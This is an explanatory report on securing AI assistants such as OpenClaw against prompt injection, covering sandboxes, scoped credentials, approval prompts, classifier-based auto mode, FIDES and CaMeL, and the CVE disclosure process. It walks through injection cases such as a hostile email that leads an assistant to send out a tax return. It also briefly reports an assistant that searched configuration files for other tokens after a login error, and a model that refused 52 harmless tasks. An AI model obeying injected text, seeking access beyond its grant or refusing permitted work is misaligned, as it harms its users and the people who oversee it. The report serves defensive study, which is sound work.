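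These limits fail if someone can loosen the sandbox's settings, which was the weakness in OpenClaw's containers. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped only 17 per cent of attacks on average. Sandbox escapes and indirect prompt injection were the hardest to stop. A strict sandbox would presumably have stopped more attacks than the defaults did.

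Few owners do that, probably because it takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Even installing a software library usually requires network access.

A sandbox around commands also doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from sending email. The email tool is normally separate and runs outside the container with the owner's mail credential, so an attacker can send the tax return without using the shell.

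### Credentials the model cannot read

The most common advice in Akhond and colleagues' collection, at 27 per cent, was to give the assistant less access. One commenter suggested a separate GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone else has to accept. A hijacked assistant with that token could propose bad code but couldn't publish it.

A credential broker goes further by keeping tokens in a separate program that makes requests for the assistant. To save a draft reply, the assistant sends the broker a request. The broker checks whether the action is allowed, adds the mail token, contacts the mail provider and returns the result. The token never enters the model's context or a command's environment variables, so an injected instruction can't make the assistant reveal it.

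For this to work, the broker has to run under another account or on another machine. Otherwise, a command running as the same user could read its files. The broker also has to set the destination itself. OpenClaw's own client kept the gateway token away from the model but let a tool call set the address, so it sent the token to whatever address the attacker named.

Tokens that expire after a few minutes are less useful to a thief who copies one. They don't stop a hijacked assistant, which can keep requesting new ones from the broker for as long as the attack lasts. Only narrowing the tokens' scope limits what the assistant can do in that time.

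Narrow credentials also offer very little protection if broader ones are stored where the assistant can read them. Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its internal incident log and involving no attacker, in which an assistant met a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

Limiting each token's permissions takes setup work for every connected service, and some tasks will fail because the token doesn't cover them. Services may also bundle permissions, so a token that allows saving drafts also allows sending them. The broker then has to block sending.

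### The hostile email under three arrangements

The table covers the case where the model follows every instruction in the email. With no limits, the assistant runs under the owner's main login. With a sandbox only, its commands run in a container that holds one project folder and has no network access, but its mail and calendar tools still have full access. In the last column, a broker also restricts the assistant to reading the past day's mail, saving drafts, and creating events without guests in one calendar.

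| What the attacker wants | No limits | Sandbox only | Sandbox and scoped credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys, browser sessions, personal files | Read, send out, delete | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Project folder | Read, change, send out | Read, change, send out by email | Read, change |
| Past day's mail | Read, forward, delete | Read, forward, delete | Read |
| Older mail | Read, forward, delete | Read, forward, delete | Out of reach |
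| Messages in the owner's name | To anyone | To anyone | Drafts only |
| Calendar | Read, change, invite strangers | Read, change, invite strangers | Add events |
| The summary the owner receives | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify |

Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an attacker who can make the assistant forward new mail can request a reset and take over an account that the assistant never had access to. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, but scoped credentials do, as long as the owner doesn't send a draft containing the link.

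These limits also help with accidents. An assistant whose mail credential doesn't permit deletion can't empty an inbox, even if it has lost the instruction to ask first.

Some danger remains even with the restrictions in the last column. The attacker can change code in the project folder, and the owner may later run that code outside the sandbox. The owner also has to press "send" on every reply, and the assistant can no longer look up old messages. An owner who finds this tiresome may restore full access.

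### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is less restrictive. The assistant can still send mail, but the owner sees each message and its recipient first. This would stop the tax return from being sent if the owner read the prompt.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier account reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read some of what it shows them.

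Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent among people who had answered 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

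The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than at home, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic designed the comparison and was promoting the classifier at the time, but that does not easily explain the decline over a session.

Users had also been avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, about half of those using Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed any program written in a particular programming language. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

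Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with the classifier. It released this "auto mode" as a preview in March 2026, opened it to all Claude Code users in July and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode ignores users' broadest allow rules because those rules would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

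The classifier reads the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the assistant has read or the assistant's explanations of its actions. If a file tells the assistant to upload its secrets to some address "for validation" and the assistant tries to do so, the classifier receives the upload call, which the user never requested, without the file's excuse for it. A stranger's words can still reach the classifier inside a tool call, for example in the body of an email.

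In Anthropic's tests on real work, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In the misses, the classifier had usually identified the danger but counted a vague request as consent, such as treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared project's history.

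The engineers who built auto mode concede that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because few testers reviewed that carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds for those models. For OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparable automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

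After someone reported in a GitHub issue that users had trouble checking actions before they ran, OpenClaw's developers added a screen that lists pending actions for users to approve. The screen can help only owners who have turned approval on.

### Planning without reading the email

The model that chooses the next action still reads the hostile email, even though auto mode's classifier doesn't. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed avoiding this by using two models, one that plans without ever reading outside text and another that reads the outside text but has no tools.

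*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that combines this split with labels on data. One label records whether a piece of data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the program combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

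Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two rules. The first is that the decision to take a consequential action must come from trusted data. The second is that an action may send data only to that data's permitted readers. FIDES can apply the first rule to parts of a call, so that an email's recipient must come from a trusted source while its text may come from a web page.

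Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar.

1. The planning model receives the user's request, which is trusted, and asks for the emails.
2. The program labels their contents untrusted and stores them in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks the second model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The program forces the answer to be yes or no.
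4. The planning model reads the answer. An injection may have made it wrong, but one word can't carry a new instruction. The rules therefore make an exception for such short answers, although they are technically untrusted.
5. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planning model doesn't read.
6. The planning model requests a calendar event and refers to the variable by name. The program checks the rules, inserts the details and creates the event.

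The planning model never reads the fake accountant's email, so the email can't add a step that sends the tax return. It can still affect details such as the time of the meeting or the content of a summary. Someone who can observe which tools run may also infer a little about private data, since FIDES restricts direct copying but not this kind of inference.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office suite, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With the rules switched on, none did, whether the researchers used FIDES or a standard assistant. The benchmark still counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers excluded them after inspection. They did not count cases in which the program had blocked the action, the rules had permitted it, or the attack had only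 altered some text.

The next table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Task suite | Standard assistant, no rules | Standard assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The rules alone cut average completion from 84 to 42 per cent, because a standard assistant loses most of its permissions as soon as it reads something untrusted. FIDES raised the average to 50 per cent by hiding that text in variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the standard assistant under the same rules grew from 8 points to 16.

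Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable. Many banking tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a file, so a system that refuses to follow such instructions can't complete these tasks.

The perfect security score is less impressive because the labelling relied on knowing the attacks. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but the owner of a real mailbox has no list of attacked fields. Labelling everything from outside as untrusted would be safe but would probably block more work. The test also left out the forced yes-or-no answers, so it didn't measure the exception those answers need.

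### What has followed

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the same idea more strictly. The planning model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the rules before making it. An email can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

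*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later results are less favourable on performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one assistant delegates work to several specialised ones, running 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The researchers configured no security rules, so their test covers only attacks that change which actions the assistant takes.

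| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

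Fable 5 refused 52 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and its completion figures leave those tasks out. Newer models lose less task completion under CaMeL, but they also resist these particular attacks better without it. GPT-5.5's task completion fell 13 points under CaMeL, with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating its zero successful attacks as immunity, since people who adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model they tried. CaMeL's advantage is that it also limits attacks nobody has thought of yet, which seems most valuable where a mistake can't be undone.

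Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before it had any data, and sometimes it became clear only afterwards that the task needed another step.

The few attacks that got through exploited the handover between assistants. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained an injection. The first assistant treated the database text as untrusted, but then included it in its request to the messaging assistant. The messaging assistant treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. OpenClaw made a similar mistake when it stored prompts sent from one session to another as if the owner had typed them.

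The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It stopped every attack in the test but reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0 per cent.

Multi-CaMeL inherits a weakness that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. A value can stay marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it. The existing code therefore cannot uphold the design's guarantee in every case.

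### Official advice and OpenClaw's own policy

Governments have started to warn about these assistants. According to Zheng and colleagues, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC, issued an alert about serious security risks in OpenClaw. Australia's Cyber Security Centre later led joint guidance from several countries that classed autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for 2026.

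Zheng and colleagues argue that most research on the subject is too technical for many people who now use OpenClaw. They wrote seven practical steps in plain language and a skill that applies important security settings automatically. The skill could help owners who would never edit a configuration file, but they would have to trust one more skill.

The OpenClaw maintainers advise planning for the model to be manipulated. This fits the evidence on sandboxes and credential controls, which still work after that happens.

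Under the maintainers' trust model, everyone who may message the assistant shares its authority, so the program doesn't promise to protect one permitted person from another. A family or team that wants such protection needs separate assistants with separate credentials, preferably under different user accounts. The maintainers also don't treat the lack of an approval prompt as a flaw in itself, so an owner who wants prompts or a sandbox has to switch them on.

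## How a reported flaw gets a CVE number

A sandbox or a narrow credential limits what an attacker can do with a flaw, but someone still has to fix it and users have to learn about the fix. Suppose a researcher discovers that an assistant sends its access token to any server named in a crafted link. The researcher reports this privately and the developers write a fix, but the flaw still needs a CVE number and a published record.

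How long a reported flaw takes to get a CVE number depends largely on who makes the assistant. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August, set deadlines for CNAs, the organisations that may assign numbers. Developers who aren't CNAs have no deadline.

### A company that numbers its own flaws

Anyone who wants a CVE number for a flaw must first ask the CNA whose scope fits the flaw best, because the rules give that CNA the "right of first refusal". It is usually the company that makes the product. A researcher who finds a flaw in Codex, for example, writes to OpenAI, which is a CNA for its own products.

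The details of the first two stages in the timeline below come from the policy OpenAI (2025) published in November. The later stages apply to every CNA.

| Stage | What the company does | How the flaw can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Investigates; OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days | The company doesn't answer, or decides that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability |
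| Flaw confirmed | Often reserves a CVE ID and gives it to the researcher | The company considers the flaw too minor for a number |
| Fix ready | Publishes an advisory containing the ID | The company never discloses the flaw and has to withdraw the ID |
| 24 hours after the ID is public | Should have published the CVE record | The company is late, but has broken no firm rule |
| 72 hours after the ID is public | Must have published the CVE record | The company misses the deadline, and another authority may have to step in |

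A reserved ID is only a number set aside for later use. Scanners need the published record, which must name an affected product, describe the flaw, give its type and link to a public source. Since August, a CNA that can't yet determine the type may publish the record without it and add it later.

Some companies assign numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk, a practice known as a "bug bar". A researcher who disagrees with a refusal can dispute it with the CVE Program, run by the non-profit MITRE. If the dispute is valid, MITRE's CNA of last resort can assign the number in the company's place. MITRE then handles the case as an ordinary request and prioritises it among the others waiting.

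### After 72 hours of silence

If a flaw is already public, for example in a blog post, the responsible CNA loses its first claim to assign a number when it declines a request or leaves it unanswered for 72 hours. A Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must then decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct the CNA of last resort, or another CNA with a suitable scope, to assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

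If everyone took all the time allowed and then passed the case on immediately, the CVE number would arrive after six days. The record could take another three days. But the second period starts only when the Root learns of the problem, so someone has to notice the lack of a response and complain.

Actual waiting times vary far more. Eylam Milner, co-founder of Echo, which is a CNA, told IT Pro (*CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, 2026) that some flaws get CVEs almost immediately while others take weeks or months, depending on who assigns and publishes them. He gave no figures and was speaking about software in general.

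The 72-hour limit does not apply to flaws that are still private. The CVE Program requires CNAs to respond to requests "in a timely manner" and only recommends that they publish their expected response times. A company that doesn't respond can therefore delay a private report longer than a public one, which could tempt a frustrated researcher to publish the flaw before a fix exists.

Since version 4.2.0, a CNA must offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that restrict assigning and publishing it, or it loses its right of first refusal. A company that took requests only through a bug-bounty programme with a strict secrecy clause would presumably lose that right. The 72-hour limits aren't in the list of changes from the previous version, so they already applied when OpenClaw's advisories began to appear in January.

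### An open-source project that isn't a CNA

A researcher who finds a flaw in OpenClaw reports it to the maintainers, who can draft a private advisory on GitHub while they work on the fix. GitHub gives the advisory a GHSA identifier automatically. As a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), GitHub can also assign a CVE ID to a flaw in a project it hosts, but only if the maintainers request one, and they can publish the advisory without doing so.

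| Stage | What happens | How the flaw can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The researcher contacts the maintainers | Nobody answers |
| Fix in progress | The maintainers can ask GitHub for a CVE ID | They don't ask |
| Advisory published | Users can read about the flaw and the fix | If the advisory has no CVE ID, no deadline for a record begins |
| Any time afterwards | The researcher, a security company or the maintainers can ask another authority for an ID | Nobody asks, or it is unclear which authority should act |
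| Request received | The authority checks the evidence and looks for duplicates | The request waits in a queue, or the authority doubts the flaw |
| ID made public | The authority should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72 | The authority misses the deadline |

The deadlines for publishing a CVE record start when the CVE ID becomes public, not when an advisory comes out. If neither the maintainers nor anyone else requests an ID, the flaw can go unnumbered indefinitely without anyone breaking a rule.

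Many OpenClaw flaws stopped at this point. Socket, a software security company, reports that VulnCheck asked to handle 170 OpenClaw advisories that had no CVE IDs. OpenClaw's maintainers were publishing more than 12 advisories a day in late February, so an optional step would have been easy to skip. The advisories still gave users the details of the flaws and the fixes, which was probably more urgent.

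Someone other than the maintainers can also request or assign the number. According to a CVE Program announcement, VulnCheck is a CNA for flaws that it discovers or receives from others, unless they are in another CNA's scope. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, counts 7,824 records from VulnCheck over 180 days, or about 43 a day.

The entry concerns a flaw in how OpenClaw protects credentials, which became public on 28 May and affects versions before 2026.5.12. VulnCheck assigned the number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the CVE Program, added an assessment to the record on 16 June. The record must have existed by then, so the number took at most 19 days. The outside route can therefore work fairly quickly, though one case is weak evidence about other flaws.

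If no other CNA covers the product, the request goes to a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers the supplier to make the request, but accepts one from the discoverer if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached. The requester must identify the affected product, categorise the flaw, and state in good faith that the flaw is valid and has no CVE number yet. Before publishing a record, MITRE also checks, as far as is practical, that there is reasonable evidence for the flaw and that its essential details are public.

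MITRE mostly waits for outsiders to request CVE numbers, and acknowledges that in the past nobody did so for some important vulnerabilities. It also expects products without a supplier CNA to have few users and their flaws to be less risky on average. That is probably true of most small projects, but not of OpenClaw.

It can also be unclear who should assign an ID, because GitHub, VulnCheck and MITRE can all number OpenClaw flaws under some conditions. If two of them number the same flaw, one ID has to be withdrawn later, and if each assumes that another is handling it, the flaw gets no ID. The rules now recommend that CNAs coordinate before numbering a public flaw. CNAs can also claim a flaw informally, which they call "dibs", as VulnCheck did for the 170 advisories.

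### Which makers of assistants are CNAs

OpenAI's scope for assigning CVE numbers covers the software it distributes, and its policy gives particular weight to flaws that users must act to fix. A flaw in the local Codex program could therefore get a number. A flaw in the remote computer that a "dot" uses probably wouldn't, because OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. OpenAI also excludes misconfigurations and anything it considers unimportant. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or other unwanted model behaviour.

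Microsoft, Google and Apple also issue their own CVE IDs, as Mosk notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), so they can number flaws in their assistants without waiting for anyone else. But each company also decides whether a flaw in its own product deserves a number, and an outsider who disagrees has to go through a dispute process.

Anthropic was apparently not yet a CNA in April 2026. Johannes Kaspar Clos of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, called it a potential one that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). It may have become one since. In the same article, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability disclosure work, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program.

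OpenClaw doesn't appear to have become a CNA either. VulnCheck isn't allowed to assign a CVE number to a flaw within another CNA's scope, so its assignment of CVE-2026-53840 suggests that no other CNA covered OpenClaw in late spring. The project could have become a CNA or named a preferred one since then. Becoming a CNA would give its maintainers the first right to assign CVE numbers to flaws in OpenClaw, but they would also have to meet deadlines, do paperwork and answer requests.

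### More findings than people can process

Requests for CVE numbers have multiplied because AI tools can now find flaws quickly. The CVE Program published 48,171 records in 2025. By 18 September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 for the year, with 96,000 projected by the end of December, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast about 50,000 for the whole year.

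Serious flaws increased too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that June had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs as any month before April. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws with little human help.

At a forum on AI-found flaws on 30 July, Daniel Larson of CISA described their effect on the CNAs of last resort (CVE Program, 2026). AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and in components embedded in other software, where it may be unclear who should assign a number. The CNA then needs the supplier's help to confirm the flaw, but the supplier may be overloaded too. Meanwhile, queues grow and researchers plan to publish sooner.

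Survey participants at the forum reported the same strain. Some said the number of reports had grown tenfold or more, and others described delays in issuing and publishing CVEs. Many complained of duplicates and false alarms. Reports with obvious mistakes were becoming rarer, but polished reports of flaws that didn't exist took longer to dismiss. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and people with a backlog may have been more likely to attend, so it is better evidence of what the problems are than of how large they are.

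Some participants said that AI also saved them work by drafting CVE records, reproducing flaws and spotting patterns across large sets of reports. Researchers tended to be the most positive about automation, while open-source maintainers generally said it did little to reduce their manual work. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine pointed out that CVE procedures suit organisations with a security team better than they suit volunteers.

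More CNAs would spread the work of assigning numbers, but someone who understands the product would still have to check each report. The CVE Program already had 502 CNAs by the end of March. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked companies that depend on open-source software to contribute patches and expertise as well as reports.

Anthropic employs six outside security firms to check candidate flaws that its models find in other people's software, but it acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported to the maintainers because of limited capacity. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the count of identifiers on its public dashboard includes both CVE and GHSA identifiers, so it doesn't show how many of the reported flaws have CVE IDs.

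MITRE planned several improvements to its last-resort service for the second half of 2026. If it can confirm that a request comes from the product's real supplier, it intends to pass the information on to users more quickly and directly. A new request form collects more of the necessary details at the start, and MITRE wants better tools for sorting claims. The first change could help OpenClaw if its maintainers sent requests themselves, but it would not help with advisories that nobody submits.

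In September CISA published a plan for improving the CVE Program, with the CNA of last resort as one of six areas of work. The plan suggested ways to measure progress but set no targets or deadlines. A researcher waiting for a number still can't predict how long the wait will be.

### Letting AI companies number what they find

One response is to let the companies whose models find the flaws assign more of the CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which these companies would act as CNAs for flaws they discover in other people's products.

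A participant must give reproducible evidence, have a person validate the finding, check for duplicates and notify the supplier before publishing. It should propose a fix where it can, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. If the supplier is a CNA, the participant may not assign the CVE number. If the supplier's security policy names another CNA, the participant must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.

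If a supplier isn't a CNA, the participant can assign a number and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so. The supplier may choose a different CNA during that time. A busy project like OpenClaw could get CVE records without requesting them, although the participant would still have to coordinate the disclosure with its maintainers. Seventy-two hours is a short time to choose a CNA, but the supplier doesn't have to finish the fix by then.

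Participants should also assign CVE numbers to all eligible flaws they disclose publicly, regardless of severity. OpenAI's policy for its own products is narrower. If OpenAI joined, it could assign numbers to minor flaws in other companies' software but not to similar flaws in its own.

The document's opening leaves unclear whether the pilot should concentrate on the AI companies' own products or on any widely used software. The wider reading seems right, since the CVE Program later recommends testing products from unresponsive suppliers and products that no supplier CNA covers. OpenClaw would be in the latter group.

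The pilot would help only with flaws that the participating companies find themselves. It doesn't make them responsible for numbering old advisories, such as the 170 that VulnCheck claimed. The CVE Program has promised to formally review the pilot's benefits, risks and workload, and may then continue, change or end the pilot. The program doesn't name the participants or give a start date in the document, and no results seem to be public yet.

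### What Project Glasswing did to disclosure

The largest study of AI-assisted discovery so far covers companies that already have staff to handle the results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, studied the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. His data covered about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026.

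The companies' disclosures had been fairly steady until they almost doubled in March, when some partners were already using the model. By June they were more than four times their 2025 average. Other things also changed during those months, so Mosk compared the companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models.

Relative to those firms, the companies with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 per company each month. They disclosed roughly two and a half times as many flaws with a high potential impact. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so a sharp rise in findings doesn't have to overwhelm a well-staffed supplier.

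This is weaker evidence about volunteer projects. Several of the companies are CNAs and all had early access to the tool, while a small open-source team may receive hundreds of reports produced by someone else's tool. Mosk also found that outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, but about two and a half times as many in other suppliers' code. Some of those suppliers probably aren't CNAs, so this shift probably sent more requests for CVE numbers to GitHub, VulnCheck and MITRE, though the study doesn't measure that.

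The comparison also has weaknesses. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese law restricts what researchers may publish before a fix exists. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around the launch, which makes the comparison more credible. A second comparison, with large companies outside China, had to stop in May because some of those companies may have gained access in June.

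Mosk's data come almost entirely from CVE records, supplemented by a Chinese database. A flaw with only a GHSA identifier doesn't appear. The study therefore counts the flaws that companies disclosed and numbered, but can't show how many they found or how many of those were never disclosed or numbered.

### Whether more records mean more risk

A flaw exists before anyone gives it a number, so a rising CVE count may only mean that people are documenting more of the existing flaws. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security made this argument in his talk at the July forum, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He pointed out that CVE is a naming system and that more organisations now take part in it. Only a small fraction of the flaws they record need urgent action.

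Other speakers agreed that disclosures were growing much faster than attacks. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable noted that a CVE record identifies a flaw but isn't enough for an organisation to decide whether to fix it first. To decide that, an administrator needs to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they could reach the affected program.

Mosk's results support this argument. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing companies' disclosed flaws within a month. Afterwards the share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Some of that decline reflects the rise in disclosures, because the share halves if disclosures double and attacks stay the same. The number of exploited flaws is a more useful measure, and it didn't change in his comparison with large companies outside China. Publishing many more records doesn't seem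 to have led to many more successful attacks, at least in the first few months.

The catalogues he used list only exploitation that someone has noticed, and he couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes. More records create work even when the danger hasn't increased, because someone has to decide which ones matter. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it.

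If VulnCheck assigned CVE numbers to all 170 OpenClaw advisories in one day, OpenClaw's CVE count would jump even though its code had not become less secure. An administrator's scanner might then report many new warnings about old versions that had already been on the laptops for months.

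## Which flaws of an AI assistant count as vulnerabilities

Before VulnCheck or any other CNA can assign a CVE ID to one of the 170 OpenClaw advisories, it has to decide whether the advisory describes a vulnerability. That decision is usually easy for a broken permission check but harder when a model has followed an instruction in a stranger's email.

### The CVE Program's definition

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading private files, changing them or making them unusable. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

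An assistant's behaviour can therefore count as a vulnerability without an identifiable coding mistake. An assistant that emails a tax return to a stranger could qualify even if every function worked as its developer intended. But few developers have written down everything their assistant should prevent, so a CNA often has to work out what users could reasonably expect.

Seven clauses in the rules for CNAs matter most for AI assistants.

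| Clause | What a CNA should or must do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3 | Treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities | Recommended |
| 4.1.6 | Not count the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | Recommended |
| 4.1.7 | Not count general-purpose, deliberately malicious code | Mandatory |
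| 4.2.3 | Not decide on the type of technology alone, AI included | Mandatory |
| 4.2.11 | Give separately fixable flaws separate CVE IDs | Recommended |
| 4.2.14 | Where programs share a specification, give each vulnerable program its own ID if a secure way to use the specification exists, and assign a single ID if none does | Mandatory |
| 4.4.3 | Assign an ID if still unsure after a good-faith effort | Recommended |

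The CVE Program revised rules 4.1.3 and 4.1.6 in August 2026. The changes don't affect existing CVE numbers, but they would presumably apply if a CNA now took up an OpenClaw advisory from February.

CNAs should also accept a supplier's finding that its own product has a vulnerability, though the rules have no matching clause for a supplier's denial. OpenClaw's maintainers published the 170 advisories themselves, so most of these flaws should qualify as vulnerabilities with little dispute.

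### Six cases

OpenClaw's command checker approved some commands that did more than it had detected. Clause 4.1.6 does not exclude these bypasses from counting as vulnerabilities, even though no checker can foresee every trick. An allowlist is a rule about which programs may run, and each bypass broke that rule through a specific error that the developers could repair.

The online edition of CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, lists related CVE records. One of them, CVE-2026-78379, concerns a similar flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for assistants. A crafted prompt could run Python code on the host without human consent by using one tool to pass another a setting that skipped the consent request. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. It is less clear whether bypassing a filter that only searches commands for suspicious words counts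 as a vulnerability, because everyone expects such a filter to miss some harmful commands.

The CNA also has to decide how many flaws there are. OpenClaw's broken-line, busybox and shortened-option errors needed different repairs, so they should have three IDs. A CVE count also depends partly on how developers organise their code. The thirteen flaws in sender checks were spread across separately written chat adapters, so they could get up to thirteen IDs, whereas a mistake in one shared function would have got one.

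A prompt injection flaw that leaks data is eligible for a CVE record if the program omitted a check it should have made. CVE-2024-3303 affected GitLab EE, an edition of the GitLab platform for managing software projects. According to the record listed by CWE, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a task or bug report that only some people may read). GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, and the record was published in February 2025. The case needed little judgment because an attacker could cause the leak and GitLab could fix it.

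The case of the emailed tax return is less clear. If the mail tool was supposed to ask before emailing strangers and didn't, the case resembles GitLab's. If the tool's maker never promised such a check, the CNA has to decide whether users could expect one anyway.

Some injections only defeat a guardrail, for example by making the assistant write something its maker has forbidden. If no attacker gains access and nothing becomes unavailable, CNAs shouldn't treat this as a vulnerability. Clause 4.1.6 supports this, but its exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques is hard to apply. Most injection defences fail often against attackers who adapt, and the CVE Program doesn't specify how often a defence must fail to count as ineffective.

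In November 2026, VulnCheck published CVE-2026-126767 for a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. A logged-in user could make the product's chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. The record, listed under CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes the harm: these instructions could help someone write further injections. VulnCheck was generous to count this as a vulnerability, and a stricter CNA might have refused to assign it a CVE.

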